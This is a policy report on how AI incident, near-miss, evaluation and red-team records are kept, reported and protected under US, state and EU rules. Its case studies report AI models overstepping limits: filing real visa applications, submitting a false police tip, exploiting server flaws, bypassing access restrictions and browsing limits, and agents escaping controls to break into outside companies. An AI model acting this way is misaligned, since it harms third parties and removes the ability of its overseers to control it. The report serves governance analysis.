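# Should AI Incident and Evaluation Records Be Treated as Critical National Data?

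## What the records contain and what protected status would mean

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep records of how those systems fail, as do the outside evaluators and government bodies that test them. The records include logs of what a system did, reports on accidents and close calls, and test results, some from tests in which people tried hard to make the system misbehave. Other developers, regulators and insurers could learn from this material, but some of it would also help a hacker or a lawyer suing the company. During 2026, developers disclosed a series of cases in which models acted on real computer systems in the middle of a test, and who should hold and see such records became a practical question for the US government. One proposal is to treat them as "critical national data".

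### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

In 2026 a model under test at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department without being told to. It filed one in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real form on the department's live website and submitted that (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports no harm from the applications. It cites a department official who said that the department had processed none of them and that the model had not hacked any department systems.

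ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes a second case. On the night of July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The tip went to spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and never reached a homicide detective. Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the department on October 7.

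The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to notice what its model had done and nine more to tell the police, so a strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the last nine days.

On October 9, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It lists form submissions as well as cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

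### Five kinds of record

The least processed record of such a case is the log, or transcript, a step-by-step trace of what the model read and did. For the visa filings, a complete log would contain the original instruction, the failed page load, the search for another copy of the form, the address of the live site and whatever the model typed into it. It would not show which safeguards the company had documented, what risks it had assumed away or who had to approve changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) argues that investigators also need this kind of organisational information.

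Logs are useful only if someone has kept them and can search them, and searching them is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier and more serious set of events, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during hacking tests. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins but missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The January break-in was discovered only because the transcript still existed seven months later.

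A near-miss report covers an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose a network filter had stopped the model just before it submitted the first visa form. The report would describe what the model attempted, what stopped it, and ideally whether the filter was there for that purpose or caught the attempt by luck. One accident is evidence of one failure, as Hoefer points out, while many near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing. Near misses are also very easy to conceal, because nobody outside the company has noticed them.

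An evaluation record contains the result of a test together with the method, model version and conditions that a reader needs to interpret it. Twenty stray visa applications would be an alarming rate in fifty test runs but far less so in ten million, and the log of a single run doesn't show the total. In the hacking tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released versions. Someone who saw only the result, "model breaks into three companies", without these conditions would draw the wrong conclusion about the product on sale.

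A red-team finding is a weakness that people or systems discover by deliberately trying to make an AI system fail. Neither Anthropic case produced one, because nobody was attacking the model. To get one, a tester might break the practice form on purpose, watch whether the model looks for the live one, and then try different wordings until it does so every time. The finding would include the wording, which would help whoever has to fix the model but could also help an attacker cause the same failure.

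The last type of record is the root-cause report, which explains why an incident happened. For the police tip, part of that explanation is already public. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, open accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit "anything destructive", but, as ABC News quotes the company, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A full report would also explain why nobody had thought of forms, why the exercise ran on live websites, and what took 72 days. According to Hoefer, a candid report would set out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same document. Candor can therefore increase the company's legal risk.

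### What counts as an incident

Which of these events would enter a collection of "incidents" depends on the definition, and the main definitions disagree more than their wording suggests.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure (the systems a country cannot safely do without), legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls events that could have caused harm but did not "hazards", and its news monitor collects both kinds. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers the break-ins during the hacking tests, which involved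 actual unauthorised access to outsiders' systems.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, has a broader scope. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. This definition still centers on harm, so a model that bypasses its restrictions and then does nothing of consequence fits it poorly.

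In October 2026, the US government set out to capture that last kind of event. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a "control incident". This occurs when an AI agent, a system that can act on its own, takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set up to limit the task or keep humans in oversight of the agent. Those measures can be explicit or implicit. An event can qualify without causing harm or affecting anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

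The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, which come from an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or information. One event can be both, as the break-ins were.

The US definition excludes anything an AI system does because somebody told it to. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys it (prompt injection), the agencies regard the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. Most successful red-team attacks would presumably be excluded for the same reason, as would ordinary misuse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) mentions a $25.6 million financial scam that criminals carried out with the help of AI. Despite the victim's large loss, the definition would presumably exclude this case because the AI did what the criminals wanted.

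Applying the three definitions to three cases gives roughly this result:

| Definition | Visa applications | False police tip | $25.6 million scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Probably not, since no harm followed | Probably not, since no detective saw it | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Arguable | Probably, as a near harm | Yes |
| US control incident | Yes | Probably, if a ban on false tips was an implicit limit | No |

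The OECD and US rows are nearly opposites. An archive based on the OECD row would omit the visa applications, while one based on the US row would omit the scam. Statutes are narrower still. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 attach their duties to "serious" or "critical safety" incidents, which they define largely by grave harm.

Definitions of "near miss" also vary. Wei and Heim count near misses as a type of incident, whereas the US agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident. A collection that people are supposed to learn from should be inclusive. It should define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it, and include near misses as a separate class. Any such scheme also needs to mention evaluation records and red-team findings separately, because they describe tests and a rule covering only incidents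 would exclude most of them.

### Five parts of protected status

"Critical national data" is a proposed category for AI records, not an established legal one, and none of the definitions above uses the phrase. The nearest official language came after Anthropic's October disclosure, when the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, told developers that notifying the government was "a critical national security obligation". An obligation to notify doesn't settle who keeps the resulting record, who may read it or whether a court may use it. Curi and colleagues note that the statement was also unclear about penalties for staying silent.

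A real protected status would have to settle those points. It would have five components, and a legislature could enact any of them without the others.

1. A duty to make and keep the record: a developer would have to store complete transcripts of its test runs for a fixed period, so that an action in July could still come to light in September or the following spring.
2. A duty to report it: Anthropic would have had a set number of days after September 28 to tell the Philadelphia police and a government office about the tip.
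3. Protection from disclosure and from use against the reporter: an engineer could write "we forgot to forbid form submissions" without later hearing a plaintiff's lawyer read the sentence aloud.
4. A duty to analyse the record and publish the lessons: some office would compare the visa filings with similar cases at other companies, and warn all of them that a broken practice page can send a model to the live one.
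5. Secure custody: whoever holds a red-team finding would have to store it where an attacker could not get at the recipe.

The third component contains two protections that people often confuse. The first keeps a report from the public, though prosecutors may still be allowed to read it. The second, which lawyers call a use restriction, forbids anyone to use the report as evidence or as grounds for a penalty against whoever filed it, even if the report is published. Most companies probably want both, the first to avoid embarrassment and the second to avoid lawsuits.

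The second and third components also conflict with each other. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an office that can fine them. In aviation, pilots therefore send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. For AI, Wei and Heim suggest that governments might need several systems with one goal each. If they are right, a single protected status for every kind of AI record is probably the wrong design. Red-team findings mainly need to be kept secure. Root-cause reports most need the use restriction, and evaluation records are most useful when other people can read them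 with their conditions attached.

Their framework sorts reporting systems along seven dimensions, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity and what the recipient does next. None of the seven covers whether anyone kept a log. That omission is understandable in aviation or medicine, where a crash or a patient's death tends to get noticed, but it is a serious gap for AI agents, because millions of test runs can pass with no human watching. The 72 days in the Philadelphia case suggest that the duty to keep and review records may matter more than the duty to report.

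People who disagree about protected status mostly disagree about which of its components to adopt. Those who favour an independent custodian, a body outside both the companies and their regulators, want all five, and put most weight on protecting reporters and publishing lessons. Those who would treat the records as national security information give priority to compulsory reporting and secure custody, which would leave the lessons circulating mainly among officials and cleared experts. Advocates of public records want the duties to keep, report and publish, and would give up much of the secrecy to get them. Under company ownership, the developer holds the records and trade secret law shields them. The developer then largely decides which names and details to leave out, as Anthropic did in October.

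## What happens to the records today

No single law governs what a developer must do with these records. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have each written rules for advanced AI, the White House has issued a demand that is not backed by a statute, and three federal agencies have published voluntary guidance. The easiest way to see how these differ is to follow one event that several of them might have covered.

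### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that some of its AI agents had escaped the company's controls, got onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that lawmakers have been debating stronger controls ever since. The breach would presumably count as both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident under the US agencies' definitions.

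In California it did not count. State officials said that the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a think tank that studies AI governance. The law in question is SB 53, which covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", and Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds of event that qualify:

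- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The statute reserves that phrase for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
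- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The breach apparently injured nobody, which rules out the clauses on model weights and loss of control. The deception clause comes closest to applying, since it requires no injury. But getting past a control does not necessarily deceive the people who run it, and the state would also have had to conclude that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. So although the agents escaped their developer's control and broke into another company, they did not cause a reportable loss of control under California's definition.

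OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and most of its large competitors have signed to show that they comply. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. A break-in without casualties therefore fits the European rules far more easily than the Californian ones.

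Under the Code, a signatory's report should cover the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and, in time, the root cause. The signatory should provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer writes these reports itself. GovAI points out that the EU regime does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

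The investigation that did take place was voluntary. GovAI says that it produced concrete lessons about what has to change, but that its narrow scope left important questions unanswered. This is roughly what one would expect when the company under investigation can decide how much to reveal. The notice to Brussels may have prompted some useful questions, but it gave other developers no right to the answers.

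No reporting system revealed this class of incident. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, the developers' own announcements, companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators.

### The reporting laws side by side

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to the breach, and it probably wouldn't have changed much if it had. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version borrows California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The details of New York's law below come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which goes through the statute by section number.

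The EU has two columns because Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, while the Code of Practice covers the powerful general-purpose models that many products are built on.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition as California | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model |
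| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | New state office for digital governance; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
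| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | No | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Evaluation results | Published summaries, plus confidential summaries on internal use | Published transparency reports | In the technical file, open to authorities | In a model report to the AI Office |
| Retention | Unredacted originals of published documents, 5 years | No specified set of test logs | System logs, at least 6 months; technical file, 10 years | Incident documentation, 5 years; evaluation documentation, 10 years |
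| Public access | Exempt from records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No routine publication of reports | No routine publication of reports |
| Use restriction | None | None | None | None |

What triggers a report matters more than the deadline for filing it, even though the deadlines look like the biggest difference between the laws. Anthropic told the police about the false police tip from Philadelphia nine days after finding it, which would be within California's 15 days but outside New York's 72 hours. Neither deadline would have applied, because a false tip that no detective reads is not a critical safety incident. When a deadline does apply, it runs only from when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened.

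Both states will also take reports from the public, which could help detect incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company whose web form fills with strange submissions may well notice the problem before the developer does, but it would have trouble showing that the problem met a threshold based on deaths and billion-dollar losses.

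California's SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, so the public can't get them through a records request. The exemption also covers employees' reports and the summaries that large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer and the office agree on another reasonable schedule. The office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

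The public gets an annual summary instead. Starting in 2027, the California office must produce a report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports begin a year later and go to the governor and legislative leaders. The first summaries may cover very few incidents if a break-in at another AI company doesn't count as one. They may also be hard to anonymise, since only a handful of companies train models this large and a serious incident at any of them would probably already be in the news.

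It is also unclear whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. An annual summary could defensibly record these as one failure or as 20, but a reader comparing years or companies would need to know which count it used.

#### Hidden from the public, open to the prosecutor

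Both states' exemptions keep a report from journalists and competitors, but they don't stop the state from using it against the company that filed it. That would require a use restriction, and the table lists none.

The gap matters because the New York law penalizes developers for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks, as well as for failing to report incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an engineer writes in an incident report that the team skipped a check the framework had promised, the company must still file the report to avoid a penalty for not reporting, and the report is then good evidence that the company violated its framework. A sensible lawyer would advise the engineer to describe the incident accurately and say as little as possible about why it happened.

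Private lawsuits are a separate worry. The RAISE Act creates no new right to sue, but Bot Mutiny notes that it does not affect suits under other laws. Hugging Face, or any other victim, could still sue under ordinary tort or computer-crime law and try to obtain the company's internal documents through discovery.

#### What developers have to keep

The retention rules mostly protect documents that someone already knows are important. California's five-year rule, for example, requires developers to keep the unredacted original of any document they redact before publishing, which they may do to protect trade secrets, among other reasons. The EU Code's five-year rule covers information that signatories gather while tracking and reporting serious incidents.

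Neither rule plainly covers a transcript in which nobody has yet noticed anything wrong. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed in such a transcript until August. The closest rule is the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but it applies to systems in use, not to laboratory tests. Even if it had applied, a company that deleted its logs after six months would have erased the evidence a few weeks before the August discovery.

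Article 73 does have one provision that accident investigators would recognise. To preserve evidence, a provider must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the AI system and might compromise a later inquiry into the causes.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging what users type raises privacy concerns, and that outsiders can sometimes identify people in data that a company thought it had anonymised. Test transcripts raise fewer of these concerns because they mostly don't contain customers' conversations. Requiring developers to keep training and evaluation logs for several years would therefore avoid much of the privacy objection, though it would still cost money and create a store of material that thieves might want.

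#### Illinois and the auditors

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

Audits take place every year, whereas an incident report exists only after something has gone wrong, someone has noticed and the event has crossed a legal threshold. Depending on how much access they get, auditors could check whether a company keeps its transcripts and whether anyone searches them. Keeping and searching transcripts were the weak points in both Anthropic episodes.

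### What the federal government asks for

No federal law specifically addresses incidents at AI developers, and companies have no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Merken and Scarcella describe general laws that might still apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. Anthropic filed papers for a planned stock market listing in October 2026, so it may soon have to follow that rule. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. The Justice Department could try to apply fraud or hacking laws to a developer that knowingly or recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime.

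Each of these laws protects a particular group, such as investors or consumers. So a developer may have no clear obligation to publicly disclose something alarming it sees during a test if there is no data breach and no effect on investors or consumers.

#### The October demand

The White House tried to close that gap on October 9, when its Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The full statement, which Curi and colleagues reproduce, does not define an incident, specify what a report should contain or cite a statute. The only agreement it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. President Trump has called that memorandum "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), a phrase people generally use for agreements they can't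 enforce in court.

The statement calls for more public disclosure than the state laws do. The task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", whereas California and New York bar the public from obtaining the reports. Anthropic published its account the same evening but gave no details about the other government agencies involved, and the statement doesn't indicate whether that account was full enough.

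The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15. It put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a system through which developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. Stan adds that, according to the White House, the participants did not discuss new laws or rules. They agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability".

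The appointments are probably more informative than the statement. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force, and the official designing the reporting system works at the Pentagon, so the reports seem likely to end up with the security agencies. Andrew Ferguson, another of the task force's leaders, also chairs the FTC, one of the agencies that could bring a case over a concealed weakness. Wei and Heim would keep learning separate from accountability, but here an enforcement official helps lead the body that will receive the reports, and no one has announced any limit on what he may do with them.

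#### The key practices on evidence and reporting

NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance within days of that meeting. Four of its ten practices concern records: collecting, retaining and analysing evidence; coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; and sharing information publicly. Under the guidance, developers should preserve existing evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and keep logs that cannot be altered without detection. According to Hoefer's summary, they should then analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. The guidance also provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

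Two of the preparatory steps also matter for records. Developers should decide in advance what counts as a control incident or a near miss and how to score its severity, and they should give outsiders a way to report problems to them. The Philadelphia police could have reported the message this way if they had known which developer's model had written to them.

As written, this is the best record-keeping scheme discussed so far. It includes near misses, explicitly covers training and testing, and does not require an injury. It would cover both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. But developers can ignore it. NSA (2026), announcing the guidance, "strongly" encouraged organisations to adopt it, and the agencies can't do much more without legislation. Guidance also cannot create a new exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law that gives the public a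 right to request government records, or stop a court from admitting a report as evidence. A company that submits a frank account has to rely on whatever protections already exist.

Even the agencies describe the incidents slightly differently. The guidance counts uninstructed actions whether or not they affect anyone outside the company, but the NSA's announcement describes the incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". An engineer who read only the announcement might reasonably leave out an agent that tampered with an internal monitor and then stopped.

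Parts of the scheme are still unfinished. The guidance leaves severity scores to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists areas that need more work, including evidence collection, incident information sharing, and how to divide responsibility when one company develops a model and another deploys it.

SB 53 could make this voluntary guidance more important. The law allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or even guidance document in place of the state's own incident reporting, as long as the federal standard is at least as strict. The current key practices might not qualify, since they are optional. But if the Pentagon's system becomes more binding, reports that now go to Sacramento could go to Washington instead, where different secrecy rules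 would apply.

#### What companies tell each other

Developers can also exchange information privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes an agreement that lets firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to or manipulation of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

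This channel is the best suited to red-team findings, which other developers need but the general public mostly doesn't. It is hard to judge whether it works, because the institute found it unclear how the agreement operates and how much companies use it. Its scope is also narrow. A model that searches for a live government form because the practice copy won't load is not obviously a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability, yet another company's engineers could prevent the same mishap in an afternoon if they heard about it.

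### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals before Congress for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's reporting duties would continue alongside any that Congress added.

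The common design would do more for evaluation records than for incident records. Developers now decide most of what to test and how much of the results to publish. If a federal regulator ran or supervised evaluations, the government would hold a substantial collection of results produced under conditions it had some influence over.

They differ in how much the regulator would need to see:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Its evaluations would inform the regulator, but a poor result would not by itself breach a federal standard.
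- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The evaluation record would then work like the trial data behind a new drug: without it, the regulator would have nothing on which to base a decision.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could presumably see raw logs and failed tests that never make it into a summary.

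The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is almost exactly what happened in the Hugging Face breach. Liability would give a company a strong reason to prevent another breach, but it would give the company just as much reason to be careful about what its engineers write down after this one. If Congress adopted this liability rule without a use restriction, the people best placed to explain a failure would have more to lose by explaining it. The resident evaluators would partly address this problem because they would not depend entirely on what the company chose to write, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

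Merken and Scarcella mention a bill in Congress that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". This duty would be closer to the October guidance than to SB 53 because it would apply before anyone came to harm.

Moving records into the Commerce Department would also make them subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA exempts confidential business information and classified material, among other things, so a request for red-team results might well fail. But requests would be decided case by case, under a law Congress wrote long before such records existed. Any bill that creates a large federal store of AI evaluations should set explicit disclosure rules that treat a summary of test results differently from working instructions for an attack.

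### The gaps that GovAI found

GovAI's brief looks at the state and EU rules together and makes seven recommendations. The first two are that lawmakers should extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The cases of 2026 strongly support this. The visa applications and the break-ins during hacking tests all came from models working inside a developer's own operations, and a law written around harm from released products will tend to miss such incidents.

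Lowering the threshold so that developers must report every minor overstep could produce more reports than the recipient can handle. One review at Anthropic covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. The word "significant" in the US agencies' definition is meant to prevent this, but it lets the developer decide what counts as significant. Severity scores would help, but nobody has yet agreed on a set.

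GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face case is the best argument for them. California received no mandatory report because its reporting threshold was too high. Europe received notice, but nothing required an outside investigation or required lessons to be shared with other developers. If California had used the European trigger, OpenAI would have had to notify California too, but the open questions would probably have remained.

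The recommendation for more reliable agent attribution (ways to tell whose agent did something) addresses a problem that the other laws hardly cover. The developer has the duty to report, but it may not know that its model was responsible, and the victim may not know whom to ask. Outside researchers have identified further incidents that they allege involved OpenAI-linked agents, but without the company's logs they can do little more than allege it. The Philadelphia police had a false tip in their spam folder for more than two months and had no means of tracing it to Anthropic.

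Another recommendation, on logs, is that the rules specify which data developers must preserve. It would probably cost the least of the seven, and several of the others depend on it. If the transcripts are gone, an independent investigator can still interview people and read policies, but can't establish what the agent did. Attribution depends on the same transcripts. A preservation rule also avoids most of the dispute over secrecy, because a company can keep a log for five years without showing it to anyone.

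GovAI's remaining proposals cover what happens after a report arrives. It suggests piloting safe harbour arrangements that would reduce penalties for companies that report early and candidly. It would also require developers to plan a fix for each failure, have someone check that they carried out the plan, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. None of the regimes in force reliably does this, so a competitor can repeat a developer's mistake even when the developer has met every deadline in the table.

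## The case for a protected collection under an independent custodian

An AI company that repeats another's mistake has often never heard of the first case, because the other company had little reason to talk about it. Supporters of an independent custodian see safety records as a public good. Many people can use the records without using them up, but the company that produces them gets only a small part of the benefit, so supporters argue that companies share too few. They want the state to require or invite submissions, protect whoever files them, and spread the lessons.

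*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a national store of AI incident reports. It says that compiling the store "would constitute a national public good", which comes closest to the phrase "critical national data". Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, has argued that AI systems cause harm "without a collective memory of their failings", so companies keep making the same mistakes. McGregor also says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused.

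### Why a company stays silent

In an invented industry of five AI companies, one has a near miss and could write a candid report about it. The report would cost the company 10 in legal exposure, because plaintiffs and regulators could quote it. It would be worth 2 to the company and 4 to each of its four rivals, who could avoid the same failure. The total benefit is 2 + (4 × 4) = 18, well above the cost of 10. But the company would get only 2 of that benefit and bear the whole cost, so it would lose 8 by reporting and stays silent. If legal protection cuts the exposure to 1, the company gains 2 − 1 = 1 by reporting, so it reports.

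In this example, partial protection would produce no extra reports, because the company reports only once its exposure falls below 2, and a law that halved the exposure would still leave it at 5.

A penalty for silence could also work, but it depends on detection. If investigators uncover one hidden failure in ten, a company's loss if caught has to exceed 80 before it does better by reporting and accepting a certain loss of 8. One in ten may be too high for AI agents, given that the Philadelphia police had no way to trace the false tip to Anthropic.

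The companies could also trade reports. Suppose all five have a near miss like this one and all five report it. Each loses 10 by reporting but gains 18, 2 from its own report and 16 from the other four, so each ends up 8 ahead even without legal protection. But any one of them would do better by reading the other four reports and filing none. Croxton and colleagues offer a partial solution. Contributors could get earlier or fuller access to the collection, and those who refused to share their own reports with other contributors would lose that access. In the example, a company that didn't report would then lose the 16 it gets from its rivals' reports, so it would do better to report.

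But this only works while the lessons are limited to companies that report failures. Once the custodian publishes them, a company can read them without reporting anything. A company could also keep its access by reporting trivial failures and hiding the serious ones.

Much of a company's legal exposure is money it would owe to somebody, such as a victim or a state, so the protection in the example, which lowers the exposure from 10 to 1, may take up to 9 away from them. Supporters can correctly reply that a company that successfully hides a failure also pays its victims nothing, but that doesn't help the victims who would have found out anyway.

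### The proposals and their custodians

Croxton and colleagues would put their hub at NIST. David Robusto, who worked on that proposal, describes much the same hub in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a later memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Reporting would be voluntary, and the forms would have room for a lot of information but require very little. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and employees who reported a danger would be protected from retaliation.

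NIST is attractive because it doesn't regulate AI companies. But Croxton and colleagues would also let the hub's staff share relevant incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps "to minimize retribution" against companies that had come forward voluntarily. A company's lawyer would want to know what those steps were. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, where each of the three major bills in Congress would put its new regulator. If one passed, companies would be sending confidential reports to the same department that housed their regulator.

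In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) doubt that a voluntary system is enough. They looked at healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Their hybrid system would require companies to report certain incidents, let them report others voluntarily, and let members of the public report what they see. Reports would go to an independent outside body, and a separate board would investigate the root causes of significant incidents. One authority would set minimum standards for the data, which agencies could adapt to their own fields. Dixon and Frase left how to share and use the data to later work, so their design covers collecting reports in much more detail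 than protecting the people who file them.

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, would make reporting compulsory or voluntary depending on an incident's severity. Caroline Jeanmarie, its director of US AI governance, told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Neither the visa applications nor the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests would clearly have to be reported under this proposal. GovAI would make reporting near misses compulsory, and would add data-preservation duties and trial safe harbours to the existing state and EU regimes. In Britain, Shaffer Shane suggested in 2024 that the government's technology department might begin with a pilot database covering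 the most urgent gap.

#### The military programme

The most detailed legal text is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. A section of the May 2026 draft would create a reporting programme for AI inside the Defense Department. It defines incidents to include events in which a system "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails" and events that could foreseeably have led to significant harm. This is close to the broad definition needed for learning from incidents. The programme would also cover exploitable weaknesses, including many red-team findings.

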